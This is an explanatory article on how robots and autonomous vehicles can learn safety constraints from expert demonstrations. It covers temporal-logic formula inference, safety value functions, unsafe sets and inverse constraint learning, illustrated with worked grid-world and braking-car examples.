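# Learning safety constraints for agents from demonstrations: temporal-logic specifications and value functions

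## What does it mean to learn a safety constraint from demonstrations?

Learning a safety constraint from demonstrations means using recordings of an expert who behaves safely to infer what an automated agent has to avoid. The problem comes mostly from robotics and control engineering, where the agent is a car, a drone or a robot arm. One family of methods infers a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The other learns a function that scores the safety of each state or state-action pair.

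Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is what the agent does next, such as braking. The dynamics determine the next state from the current state and action, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The reward is a number that measures how well the task is going.

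A constraint limits what the agent may do in pursuit of reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a cost c(s, a) for each state s and action a. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a cap ε. If ε is the lowest possible total, usually zero, the constraint is hard and no trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) may break it. A higher cap makes the constraint soft, which allows some costly trajectories as long as the average total cost is at most ε.

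Normally an engineer supplies the cost and the computer looks for a policy. Here the learner has demonstrations instead of the cost. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions, from an expert, and the learner assumes the expert behaves safely.

### Why learn a constraint instead of writing it

Some safety constraints are easy to write, such as keeping a robot's arm at least ten centimetres from the table. But many are hard to write even individually, and *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes it as impractical for a user to program every constraint that a robot should obey across all its tasks. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) includes a task in which a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. Anyone can see in a camera image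 that the sweets have spilled, but there is no handy formula for "spilled" in terms of positions and joint angles. In another task from the paper, the arm may touch, push and tilt the objects around it as long as none of them topples.

Driving also has norms that people follow without ever having defined them. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example. Liu and colleagues point out that when cars merge on a highway, a gap that is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather is too short in fast traffic and bad weather. Explicit rules have unwritten exceptions too. Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025), in *FLoRA*, note that a car may sometimes exceed the speed limit while overtaking. Experts can write formal rules by hand, but the work is tedious and error-prone, according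 to Neider and Roy (2025) in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods that infer such rules from examples.

Copying the expert works while the agent stays close to what the expert did, but small errors carry it into situations that no demonstration covers, where they compound. Learning a penalty and subtracting it from the reward is somewhat better, but this can fail when the rewards change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent can take a short route worth 10 or a longer one worth 9, and the expert always takes the longer one because the short route runs through a forbidden state. A penalty of 2 for entering that state reproduces the expert's choice, since it reduces the short route's value to 8. If the longer route is then worth only 7, the agent with the penalty takes the short route, while an agent with a constraint still takes the longer one.

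### The failure set and the unsafe set

Suppose a car is at distance d from a wall and heading toward it at speed v, where d and v are whole numbers. At each step the driver either cuts the speed by 1 (never below 0) or keeps it, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. The driver fails if d drops below 0.

If the car starts at d = 2 and v = 3 and the driver brakes at every step, the speed first drops to 2 and the car moves to d = 0. The speed then drops to 1 and the car moves to d = −1, into the wall. Keeping the speed at any step would only make the car crash sooner. So at (d = 2, v = 3) the car already cannot avoid the crash, even though it has not hit anything yet.

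The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means every state with d below 0. The unsafe set contains the failure set and every other state from which no choice of actions avoids failure. A car braking fully from speed v travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops, so the unsafe set is every state with d below v(v − 1)/2.

| Speed v | Distance covered under full braking | Doomed states before any crash |
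|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | d = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | d = 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 6 | d = 0 to 5 |

The failure set depends only on where the wall is, but the unsafe set also depends on how hard the car can brake. A car that could cut its speed by 2 per step would go from (2, 3) to (1, 1) and then stop short of the wall.

Control theorists call the unsafe set the backward reachable tube of the failure set. When the failure is a collision, researchers in robot motion planning call it the region of inevitable collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. In LaValle's continuous version of the braking problem, with a maximum deceleration of 1, the stopping distance is v²/2, so the region grows with the square of the speed. The region can also look very different from the obstacles. If a small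 plane flies into a cave too narrow to turn in, the region includes the whole cave and every state from which the plane cannot avoid entering it. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, accounts for the dynamics of moving obstacles as well as those of the robot.

The distinction between failure and unsafe states also applies to tasks without collisions. In the Skittles task, the failure set contains the states with sweets already on the table. The unsafe set also contains states just after the arm has yanked up the bottom of the bag too fast, when neither slowing down nor tilting the bag can prevent a spill, so an agent that checks only for failure detects the problem too late.

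### Why safe recordings leave the constraint open

Suppose we record a driver whose reward is to cover as much ground as possible, as early as possible. From (6, 3), the driver keeps the speed once and then brakes three times, passing through (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) and stopping at (0, 0). The recording fits the rules "never let d fall below 0", "never exceed speed 3" and "stay within these five states". It also fits a driver who was following no rule.

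More safe recordings are of only limited help, because two extreme constraints can always fit them. "Everything is allowed" fits any safe recording, and "only what was shown is allowed" can be extended to include each new one. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) describes these extremes for temporal logic. The simplest formula that fits a set of good examples is *true*, which every trajectory satisfies, and the strictest description accepts only the given examples. The paper also cites Gold's 1967 result that for some classes of formal models, including those the paper studies, no learner can be sure of identifying the right model exactly from positive examples, even as the data grows without limit. Liu and colleagues find the same difficulty when learning costs, since forbidding every state the expert did not visit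 is always a trivial solution.

Chou and colleagues quantify this in a small grid world with 25 cells. Each cell may be safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, about 33.5 million. One safe demonstration reduces that number to 262,144, and four reduce it to 256. None of the remaining sets contains a visited cell, and together they cover every possible combination of the eight cells that no demonstration entered.

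### Three sources of extra information

To learn more about the constraint, a method needs information that the safe demonstrations do not contain. Most of it comes from a preference for simple or tight rules, the reward that the demonstrator gave up, and labelled failures.

Roy and colleagues use this preference for stricter rules. They limit the size of the formula, which keeps the learner from memorising the examples. Among the formulas within that limit that fit the examples, they look for one with no stricter alternative, which rules out *true*. Xiong and colleagues also learn from correct driving alone, and add terms to their training objective that restrict what the learned rules accept. Work on learned costs often uses the opposite preference. For example, the "minimal constraint" in the survey by Liu and colleagues forbids only as many state-action pairs as are needed to explain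 the expert's behaviour. Both choices make sense. A known reward already gives the learner grounds to forbid behaviour, so it needs a limit on how much it forbids, whereas good examples alone give it no grounds to forbid anything. Either way, the preference is an assumption about the rule. If the learned rule is too strict, the expert may break it in a later demonstration and reveal the error, but safe demonstrations cannot reveal that a rule is too lax.

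The reward provides a different kind of evidence. The recorded driver covered 6 units in four steps, but would have covered 12 at a constant speed of 3. If everything were allowed, a driver with this reward would have kept going. A speed limit of 3 doesn't explain the stop either, but "never let d fall below 0" does. Inferring a constraint from the rewarding behaviour that a safe demonstrator passed up is called inverse constraint learning. Chou and colleagues generate trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstration and break no known constraint, then infer that each of them must break the unknown one. In the grid world, this reduces the number of possible unsafe sets after four demonstrations from 256 to 3. The number goes no lower because two cells remain uncertain and no task offers a higher-reward path through just one of them.

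This approach requires the learner to know the reward and assume that the demonstrator pursued it well. A driver who brakes early out of habit looks like one who is obeying a stricter rule. Yang and Sibai replace the reward with a reference controller that ignores safety. They acknowledge a similar weakness, which is that the learned constraint is too conservative where the expert departs from that controller for reasons other than safety. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, relax the requirement to know the dynamics in advance. They fit a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations and use it to simulate nearby trajectories with higher reward, so nobody has to carry out or record an unsafe one.

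Even with the reward, several constraints fit the recording in the car example. One is "stay within these five states", and ruling it out requires a preference for simple rules. Two others are "never let d fall below 0", which forbids the failure set, and "never let d fall below v(v − 1)/2", which forbids the unsafe set. A driver who must never crash stays out of both sets, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish these two constraints, as Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025).

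Labelled failures are the most direct source of information about a constraint. One recorded crash, with the state (−1, 1) marked as failed, rules out the hypothesis that everything is allowed. But as Roy and colleagues note, collecting such examples for medical devices or self-driving cars could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. Labels can also apply to whole trajectories instead of single states. *SafeMIL* (2025) starts from a few trajectories marked as undesirable, such as a car running a red light, plus a large unlabelled mixture of good and bad driving, on the grounds that marking a trajectory is easier than scoring each time step. *OSIL* (2026) takes a similar approach. However, a label on a whole trajectory doesn't show which of its states was bad.

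When examples of real failures are unavailable, some researchers use substitutes. Yang and Sibai describe earlier methods that treat states as unsafe if they lie at the edge of the demonstrated region or result from actions the expert was unlikely to choose. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, count the expert's states as safe and the learner's own attempts as unsafe. All of these methods to some degree treat the unfamiliar as dangerous, which is cautious but often wrong. Another option is to write part of the constraint by hand. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, infers permitted car movements from examples of compliant driving plus one written rule.

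### What the two families produce

The first family produces a temporal-logic specification, a formula that a whole trajectory satisfies or violates. For the car, it might be "always d ≥ 0". It might also involve order and timing, as in a rule that a car approaching a stop sign must eventually stop. A person can read such a formula and dispute it. People also usually supply the basic conditions that make up the formula. Xiong and colleagues, for example, design these conditions by hand, and their system learns how to connect them and where to set the thresholds.

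The second family produces a score. The main one is the safety value function, which gives the lowest margin the agent will reach from a given state if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If the margin is the distance d, the value at (2, 3) is −1, because d falls to −1 even under full braking. The value is therefore already negative at a point where "always d ≥ 0" has not yet been broken. Some methods score actions as well as states. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) combines reward and safety in such scores and does not try to recover the constraint itself.

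Despite the common label, many methods in the second family do not learn from safe demonstrations alone. Nakamura and colleagues train on observations labelled safe or failed, and the data for their dynamics model include random exploration and unsafe behaviour. Neural control barrier functions are learned functions meant to mark out a set of states that the agent can always remain inside, and training them ordinarily requires examples of both safe and unsafe states. Yang and Sibai get those labels by first running inverse constraint learning, for which they need the dynamics and the reference controller as well as the demonstrations.

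## How is a temporal-logic rule inferred from recorded behaviour?

A temporal-logic learner searches for a formula that fits recorded behaviour. Many formulas usually fit, so the methods differ mainly in which one they select and what data they need to do so.

### Reading and scoring a formula

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes traces. A trace is a sequence of steps, each with a list of the conditions that hold at that step. Besides "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", the logic has four main temporal words: next, always, eventually and until. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a service robot that has to obey "always (if pickup, then next (no pickup until deliver))". After every pickup, the robot must make a delivery before it picks up anything else.

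Signal temporal logic applies the same temporal words to measurements. Its basic conditions are inequalities such as "distance above 0.25", and the temporal words can carry a time window, as in "eventually, within 9 steps". Because the conditions are numerical, a formula can have a robustness as well as a truth value. Robustness is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ from step t on.

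| Formula | True at step t if | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| x > c | x is above c at step t | x − c |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| next φ | φ is true at step t + 1 | ρ(φ, t + 1) |
| always φ | φ is true at every step from t on | the minimum of ρ(φ, s) over all s ≥ t |
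| eventually φ | φ is true at some step from t on | the maximum of ρ(φ, s) over all s ≥ t |
| φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step s ≥ t, and φ at every step from t to s − 1 | the maximum over s of: the smallest among ρ(ψ, s) and the values of φ from t to s − 1 |

Suppose a robot must stay more than 0.25 from a blue object until it is within 0.08 of a green one, and we record three steps.

| Step | Distance to blue | Margin (distance − 0.25) | Distance to green | Margin (0.08 − distance) |
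|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

To score "until", we treat each step in turn as the arrival at green and take the smallest of the green margin at that step and the blue margins before it. Step 0 scores −0.52. Step 1 scores −0.22, the smaller of −0.22 and 0.25. Step 2 scores 0.03, the smallest of 0.03, 0.25 and 0.05. The highest of the three scores is 0.03, so the robot narrowly satisfies the rule. If the second blue distance were 0.2 instead of 0.3, its margin would drop to −0.05. Step 2 would then score −0.05, still the highest of the three, and the trajectory would violate the rule.

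Robustness scores a trajectory that has already happened. For the car from the previous section that brakes fully but still hits the wall, "always d ≥ 0" has robustness −1. The safety value of a state is the highest robustness of "always d ≥ 0" that any choice of actions can achieve from there. Full braking achieves this maximum, so the safety value of the car's starting state is also −1.

### Grading demonstrations with a given formula

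Some work that combines demonstrations with temporal logic uses formulas written by the user instead of inferring them. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses such formulas to grade the demonstrations. In one example, the first formula requires the agent to reach a goal cell on a six-by-six grid within nine steps, and the second requires it to stay off the red cells. A demonstrated route that reaches the goal in time but crosses red cells satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

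Puranic and colleagues weight each formula's robustness value by the formula's priority and add up the results. They may first squash the values into a common range, since a distance and a speed are not on the same scale. A good demonstration gets a reward at every state it visits, with larger rewards toward the end, while a bad one gets a penalty only at the states that broke a hard rule. They then train a policy on the combined rewards. This makes imperfect demonstrations usable, but someone has to know the safety rule beforehand, a requirement that the inference methods are meant to remove.

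### Fitting thresholds in a template

In the simplest kind of inference, the user writes a template such as "always x < a", and the computer chooses only the numbers, here a. Maximising robustness (the margin by which a recording satisfies the formula) doesn't work if all the recordings show good behaviour. Raising a increases the margin for every recording, so the computer would choose the highest value allowed and the rule would forbid almost nothing.

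TeLEx, a tool that Jha, Tiwari and colleagues described in 2019, learns from good examples alone by scoring how tightly a rule fits them. It looks for thresholds that the recordings only narrowly satisfy. In the example with the blue object, the template "always more than c from blue" would get a c of just under 0.3, because the robot's closest distance to blue was 0.3. The robot's actual limit was 0.25, and it applied only until the robot reached green. A tight fit is therefore stricter than the true rule until some demonstrator goes right up to the limit.

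In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) doubt that tightness is the most informative measure for demonstrators heading for a goal. A robot taking the shortest route leaves large safe areas unvisited, and a tight formula would forbid entering them.

The template can be a bigger problem than the thresholds. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applies TeLEx to 20 trajectories of 24 steps each, in which an agent passes an obstacle in a corridor, ten times on each side. It tests three templates. One limits x, one limits x and y to a rectangle, and one uses two rectangles with a switching time set by TeLEx. None can express "stay out of the obstacle", because a rectangle that contains paths on both sides of the obstacle also contains the obstacle, whatever the thresholds.

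### Searching over whole formulas

Exact search also infers the structure of the formula. It normally needs a list of basic conditions and traces labelled good or bad, and it returns the smallest formula that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one.

The usual tool is a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The learner represents the unknown formula as a tree with n nodes, one for each symbol. Some variables encode which condition or operator is at each node and which nodes are its children. Others encode whether the part of the formula rooted at each node is true at each step of each trace. The constraints require these values to match the meaning of the operators, and the whole formula to be true on the good traces and false on the bad ones. If there is no solution, no formula of that size fits, and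 the learner tries n + 1.

*Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (Roy, Fisman and Neider, 2020) extends this search to the Property Specification Language, an industry standard that is richer than linear temporal logic. For example, it can express that an event happens at every n-th step, which linear temporal logic cannot.

With only a few labelled traces, the smallest formula that fits them can be very different from the intended one. Suppose the service robot has two labelled traces. In the good one it picks up an object and delivers it one step later, and in the bad one it does both in the same step. If a negated condition counts as one symbol, the smallest formula that fits is "no delivery at the first step", which does not restrict what happens after a pickup.

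Errors in the data are another difficulty, since one wrong label can rule out the true formula. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarises a version of the problem in which the formula only has to agree with most of the labels, but it still assumes that the traces are correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with traces that a faulty sensor may have altered. It assumes that at most k entries in a trace are wrong, for a known k, and groups each recorded trace with every trace that differs from it in at most k entries. With two conditions, two steps and one possible error, a group has five traces. The formula must classify at least one trace in each group correctly, although a set share of groups may fail. The user can also name conditions that must appear in the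 formula.

Fahim and colleagues tested this on traces that they generated from known formulas and then corrupted. One formula, for an air-conditioning system, was "whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step". They corrupted its traces in four ways, and for three of them the method returned "whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the direction of the rule and omits the temperature condition. Six further tests used other common formulas.

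Fahim and colleagues conclude that their method's formulas are closer to the true ones than those of an existing solver-based learner, but they judged this by inspection and leave a distance measure to future work. The method did not recover the true formula in any of the ten tests. In one test, it returned "x₀ does not happen at the first step" when the true rule was "x₀ never happens". This would be a serious error in a safety constraint, because the returned rule allows x₀ at every later step.

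### Choosing a formula without bad examples

The formula *true* fits any set of good examples, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing a formula. Roy and colleagues set a size limit and look for a formula that fits the examples and has no stricter alternative within the limit that also fits. Such a formula is called language-minimal, where a formula's language is the set of traces it accepts. A learner can find one by starting with a formula that fits and repeatedly replacing it with a stricter one that also fits, until there is none.

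The inferred formula depends on the size limit. If the robot never came too close to blue and ended at green, both "clear of blue until at green" and "always clear of blue, and eventually at green" fit the recording. The second formula is longer and stricter, since it also forbids approaching blue after reaching green. The learner will choose it if the size limit allows, even if the demonstrator had only the first in mind. A single recording in which the robot reaches green and then passes close to blue would rule out the second formula.

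#### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian method gives each candidate formula a probability instead of choosing one outright. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the candidates to formulas with three parts:

- conditions that must always hold, such as avoiding collisions
- subtasks that the agent must eventually complete
- ordering rules of the form "not the second subtask until the first"

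An engineer supplies the basic conditions and the possible subtasks. A random procedure builds each formula by including each condition or subtask with a fixed probability and drawing a random ordering. This procedure determines the prior, which is the probability of each formula before any data.

Among the formulas that a demonstration satisfies, those with more clauses get a higher likelihood, because an agent that ignored the rules would be less likely to satisfy every clause by accident. If a demonstration satisfies both a five-clause formula and a three-clause formula, the five-clause formula gets 2⁵/2³ = 4 times the likelihood. After ten such demonstrations, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. A formula that a demonstration violates gets a very small but nonzero likelihood, so one bad recording doesn't eliminate it.

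The first version, from 2018, used only good demonstrations, while the later version can also use rejected ones. Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications in a synthetic task and in setting a real dinner table. They also applied the method to combat flying exercises, where its results agreed well with the judgments of an expert acting as commander.

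The weakness is that coincidences count as evidence. If every demonstrator happens to put down the fork before the cup, adding the clause "no cup until the fork" to a rule doubles the rule's likelihood with each recording. Adding a clause that the agent could not have broken has the same effect. For example, a wheeled robot always satisfies "never leave the ground", whatever the demonstrator intended.

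#### Comparison with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, avoid this last problem by asking how often random actions would satisfy each formula. This requires the dynamics as well as the demonstrations. Let p be the demonstrator's success rate under a formula and q the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy it. If N₊ demonstrations satisfy the formula and N₋ violate it, then its score, apart from a term that is the same for all formulas, is

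N₊ ln(p/q) + N₋ ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming nothing about the demonstrator's behaviour beyond the success rate.

If all five demonstrations satisfy a formula (p = 1), it scores 5 ln 2, or about 3.5, when random actions satisfy it half the time (q = 0.5), and 5 ln 100, or about 23, when they satisfy it only 1% of the time (q = 0.01). With q = 0.01, a formula that only four of the five demonstrations satisfy (p = 0.8) still scores about 16, so a formula can score well even if some demonstrations violate it. Random actions by the wheeled robot always satisfy "never leave the ground", so q = 1 and the formula scores 0.

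The formula that accepts only the five recordings would score highest, because random actions would almost never reproduce them. The pool of candidate formulas, which the user has to fix in advance, prevents that formula from being chosen.

In the paper's test task, a robot in a grid world must reach a charging tile without touching lava and, if it has stepped in water, must dry off before charging. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose this task partly because, under the drying rule, whether the robot may charge depends on where it has been as well as where it is.

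#### Cheaper routes as bad examples

The 2020 paper by Chou and colleagues applies inverse constraint learning, from the previous section, to whole formulas. The method needs good demonstrations, a bound δ on how far the demonstrator can be from optimal, the dynamics, and a cost such as path length, whose exact weights may be unknown. If a recorded path has length 12 and the demonstrator is at most 20% worse than optimal, any path shorter than 12/1.2 = 10 that meets the known constraints must break the unknown rule.

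The method turns such paths into bad examples:

1. A solver proposes a formula that fits the demonstrations, starting with the smallest size.
2. A planner looks for a path that satisfies this formula and is cheaper than the bound allows.
3. If it finds one, the path becomes a bad example and the solver tries again, with a larger formula if necessary.
4. If it finds none for any demonstration, the formula stands.

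Suppose a demonstrator visits region 1 and then region 2. The formula "eventually region 1 or eventually region 2" fits this path, but the loop rejects the formula because a path that visits only one region would be shorter. An ordering rule is harder to infer. If visiting region 1 first is the shortest way to visit both, the demonstration is no evidence that the order is required. The learner then needs a second demonstration in which the required order makes the path longer than the reverse order would.

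The solver also infers the shapes of the regions from the path. No small shift can improve a locally optimal path without breaking a constraint. So wherever a small shift would shorten the recorded path, a constraint must be in the way, which shows where the edge of a region lies. Chou and colleagues used the method on a seven-jointed robot arm and a quadrotor drone, and report that it outperformed earlier methods for learning from positive examples.

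When the dynamics are complicated, the planner may miss a better path and so fail to rule out a formula that is too lax. Other methods alternate between mining formulas and training a policy, and use the trained policy to generate the counterexamples.

### Learning an automaton instead of a formula

An automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each observation moves the system along an arrow. It can encode history, such as whether the robot is still wet. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn an automaton with probabilities on the arrows, using only good traces. The learner first builds a tree in which every demonstration is a branch, then merges states that have similar continuations. Merging makes the automaton smaller and lets it accept traces that nobody demonstrated. The probabilities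 come from how often the demonstrations took each arrow, so they reflect which ways of doing the task the demonstrator prefers.

From 1,000 sampled traces of an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, the learner recovered the exact structure of the true automaton and estimated its probabilities to within 0.02. It also learned from the five demonstrations of the water-and-lava task in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. But it also learned an accidental rule that the robot had to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying carpet, because the robot had done so in every demonstration that used the carpet.

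The more serious problem came from the setting that controls how readily the learner merges states. At 0.4, the automaton included the drying rule, but at 4 it contained no safety conditions and required only that the robot reach a charger. Neither the examples nor the learner's bias toward small automata distinguishes safety conditions from other details. Watanabe and colleagues describe the choice of setting as an open problem.

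In their solution, the user writes the safety rule. The rule for the water-and-lava task forbids lava. It also forbids charging during the ten steps after the robot enters water, unless the robot reaches the carpet first. One version of the method learns the automaton as before and then removes everything that breaks the rule. The resulting automaton is safe, but it has 13 states and 36 arrows, and the removal distorts the learned preferences. The other version tracks the rule from the start and merges two states only if they have the same status under it. This produced a smaller automaton, and the average error in its probabilities was about 22 times lower.

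Watanabe and colleagues then compute a strategy that completes the learned task whatever the surroundings do. In all 1,000 simulated runs with a moving school of fish, the robot finished the task within the predicted cost. The method learned the task and the preferences from the demonstrations, but the safety constraint was given as an input.

### Training a formula by gradient descent

Neural methods such as *TLINet* (2024) choose a formula by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce an error. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach. The formula has a fixed number of layers. The bottom layer contains inequalities, and the layers above combine them with "and" or "or" and apply "always" or "eventually". An adjustable number represents the choice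 between two operators, so training can tune it together with the thresholds and time windows.

The training data are trajectories labelled good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = −1). Apart from a constant, the loss for a trajectory with robustness ρ is β − Yρ if this is positive and 0 otherwise, where β is the desired margin. With β = 0.1 in the earlier example with the blue and green objects, the good recording has robustness 0.03 and a loss of 0.07, and the bad one has robustness −0.05 and a loss of 0.05. Both are classified correctly, but widening their margins would still reduce the loss. Among formulas that classify every trajectory correctly, training therefore favours those that separate good from bad by a clear margin. This criterion is nearly the opposite of tightness, and it makes sense only because bad trajectories stop the thresholds from drifting outward.

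Xiong and colleagues' method learns from good driving alone and uses extra training terms for this purpose instead. Chen and colleagues address a different weakness, that a formula may fit the training data but fail on new data. Their method, which they tested on traces from wireless networks, returns a set of formulas and controls the risk that none of them is accurate enough.

### Asking a person about the cases that matter

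These methods all learn from whatever recordings they are given, whereas an active learner chooses which traces to have labelled. Roy and Huang designed theirs for a teacher who cannot write temporal logic but can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far, which can mean millions of candidates. It takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis, picks another candidate, and constructs a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. The teacher labels the trace, and the learner discards every candidate that disagrees with the label, including one of these two. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the second without asking the teacher.

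For the service robot, one late hypothesis was roughly "a delivery follows every pickup". The learner asked about a trace with two pickups and then a delivery. The teacher rejected the trace, and the correct rule replaced that hypothesis. Starting from the two labelled traces described earlier, the learner needed 20 labels in total to identify the rule. It needed 16 when the teacher also gave a plain-language hint that the object should be delivered after a pickup. Because the teacher judges written traces, nobody has to carry out the bad ones.

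Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 formulas, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in four simulated environments that allowed only physically possible traces. A program given the correct formula served as the teacher. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it identified the correct formula or an equivalent one in all 180 runs. It used an average of 16.2 labels with arbitrary traces and 12.5 in the environments, including the labels for an initial sample of ten random traces.

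Shortcuts were much less reliable. When the learner compared its hypothesis with only the three smallest rivals in each round, it succeeded in 92 of 100 runs with arbitrary traces and in 40 of 80 in the environments. With arbitrary traces, 60 random tests per formula exposed every error. In the environments, the shortcut produced 135 wrong formulas across the different ways of ordering the rivals. Testing each formula on 60 random runs caught only 3 of them, and 300 runs caught only 21. The formulas that escaped detection disagreed with the correct one on at most 0.2% of random runs. They may be good enough for describing typical behaviour, but safety rules are often about such rare cases.

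Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. Using a wrong hint to exclude candidates lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%. Wrong hints did almost no harm when the learner used them only to decide which candidates to compare first.

The experiments also gave the learner help it would not have in practice. They supplied the size of the correct formula to within one symbol, and the largest formulas had only seven symbols. Raising the size limit to nine produced 31.4 million candidates in a single run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The simulated teacher also never mislabelled a trace, as a person might well do. Because the learner removes every candidate that disagrees with a label, a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the correct formula. Roy and Huang list noisy labels and a study with human users as future work.

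## How are constraints inferred from the rewards a demonstrator passed up?

Inverse constraint learning infers that a rewarding shortcut is probably forbidden if the expert never takes it. It usually starts from a known reward because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Most methods return a numeric cost for each state or action, but a recent one returns a temporal-logic formula.

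### A small example

A robot on a three-by-three grid starts in the middle of the left column and has to reach the middle of the right column. It can move up, down, left or right, and it loses one point for each step. The direct route through the centre takes two steps. The expert goes around the centre along the top row, which takes four.

The expert therefore gave up two points. The centre is the only cell on the direct route that the expert did not visit, so if the expert is good at pursuing reward, the centre must be forbidden. The route along the bottom row also takes four steps, so the expert lost nothing by not taking it, and this one demonstration gives little reason to think it is forbidden. An over-cautious learner will forbid it anyway, and much of the research on these methods aims to prevent that.

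### Trajectories that beat the demonstration

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues divides the space into cells and gives each a variable that is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The variables along a demonstration must add up to 0, and those along each better trajectory must add up to at least 1. In the example, this makes the centre unsafe and leaves the bottom row undecided.

A better trajectory that crosses ten unvisited cells is less informative than one that crosses a single unvisited cell, since any of the ten could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short pieces of a demonstration while keeping the rest fixed. If changing only one point gives a better result, the new point must be unsafe. They also test each cell by assuming it is safe and checking whether the remaining conditions can still hold. If the conditions can't hold, the cell is unsafe in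 every possible solution.

The method also has a proven limit. If the agent moves at most a distance Δx per step, the method can identify forbidden states with certainty only within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. A trajectory that goes deeper has to pass through this outer layer first, and nothing shows which of its states violated the constraint.

Demonstrations by people steering a simulated car may be imperfect, so Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. The assumed probability that a trajectory was unsafe fell from 1 to 0 as its cost rose from 90% to 100% of the demonstration's. The reconstructed constraint had a larger error than in their experiments with optimal demonstrations.

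### The most likely constraint

Several constraints may survive this process, and Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by probability. They assume that the expert usually, but not always, picks trajectories with high reward. Under a constraint C, a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has the probability

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 otherwise,

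where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the trajectories that C allows. The learner looks for the C that makes the demonstrations most probable. It must not forbid any demonstration, since that would make the probability 0. Beyond that, it should remove the trajectories that the expert would otherwise have been most likely to choose, because this makes Z(C) smaller.

Seven routes in the example take at most four steps and enter no cell twice. The direct route is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as each of the other six.

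| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7.5% |
| bottom middle | 4 | 9.6% |
| centre | 2 | 50% |
| centre and bottom middle | 1 | 100% |

Forbidding the centre explains most of the expert's behaviour. But the trivial solution in the last row, which forbids everything the expert did not do, has the highest probability. Scobee and Sastry point out that this always happens if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions.

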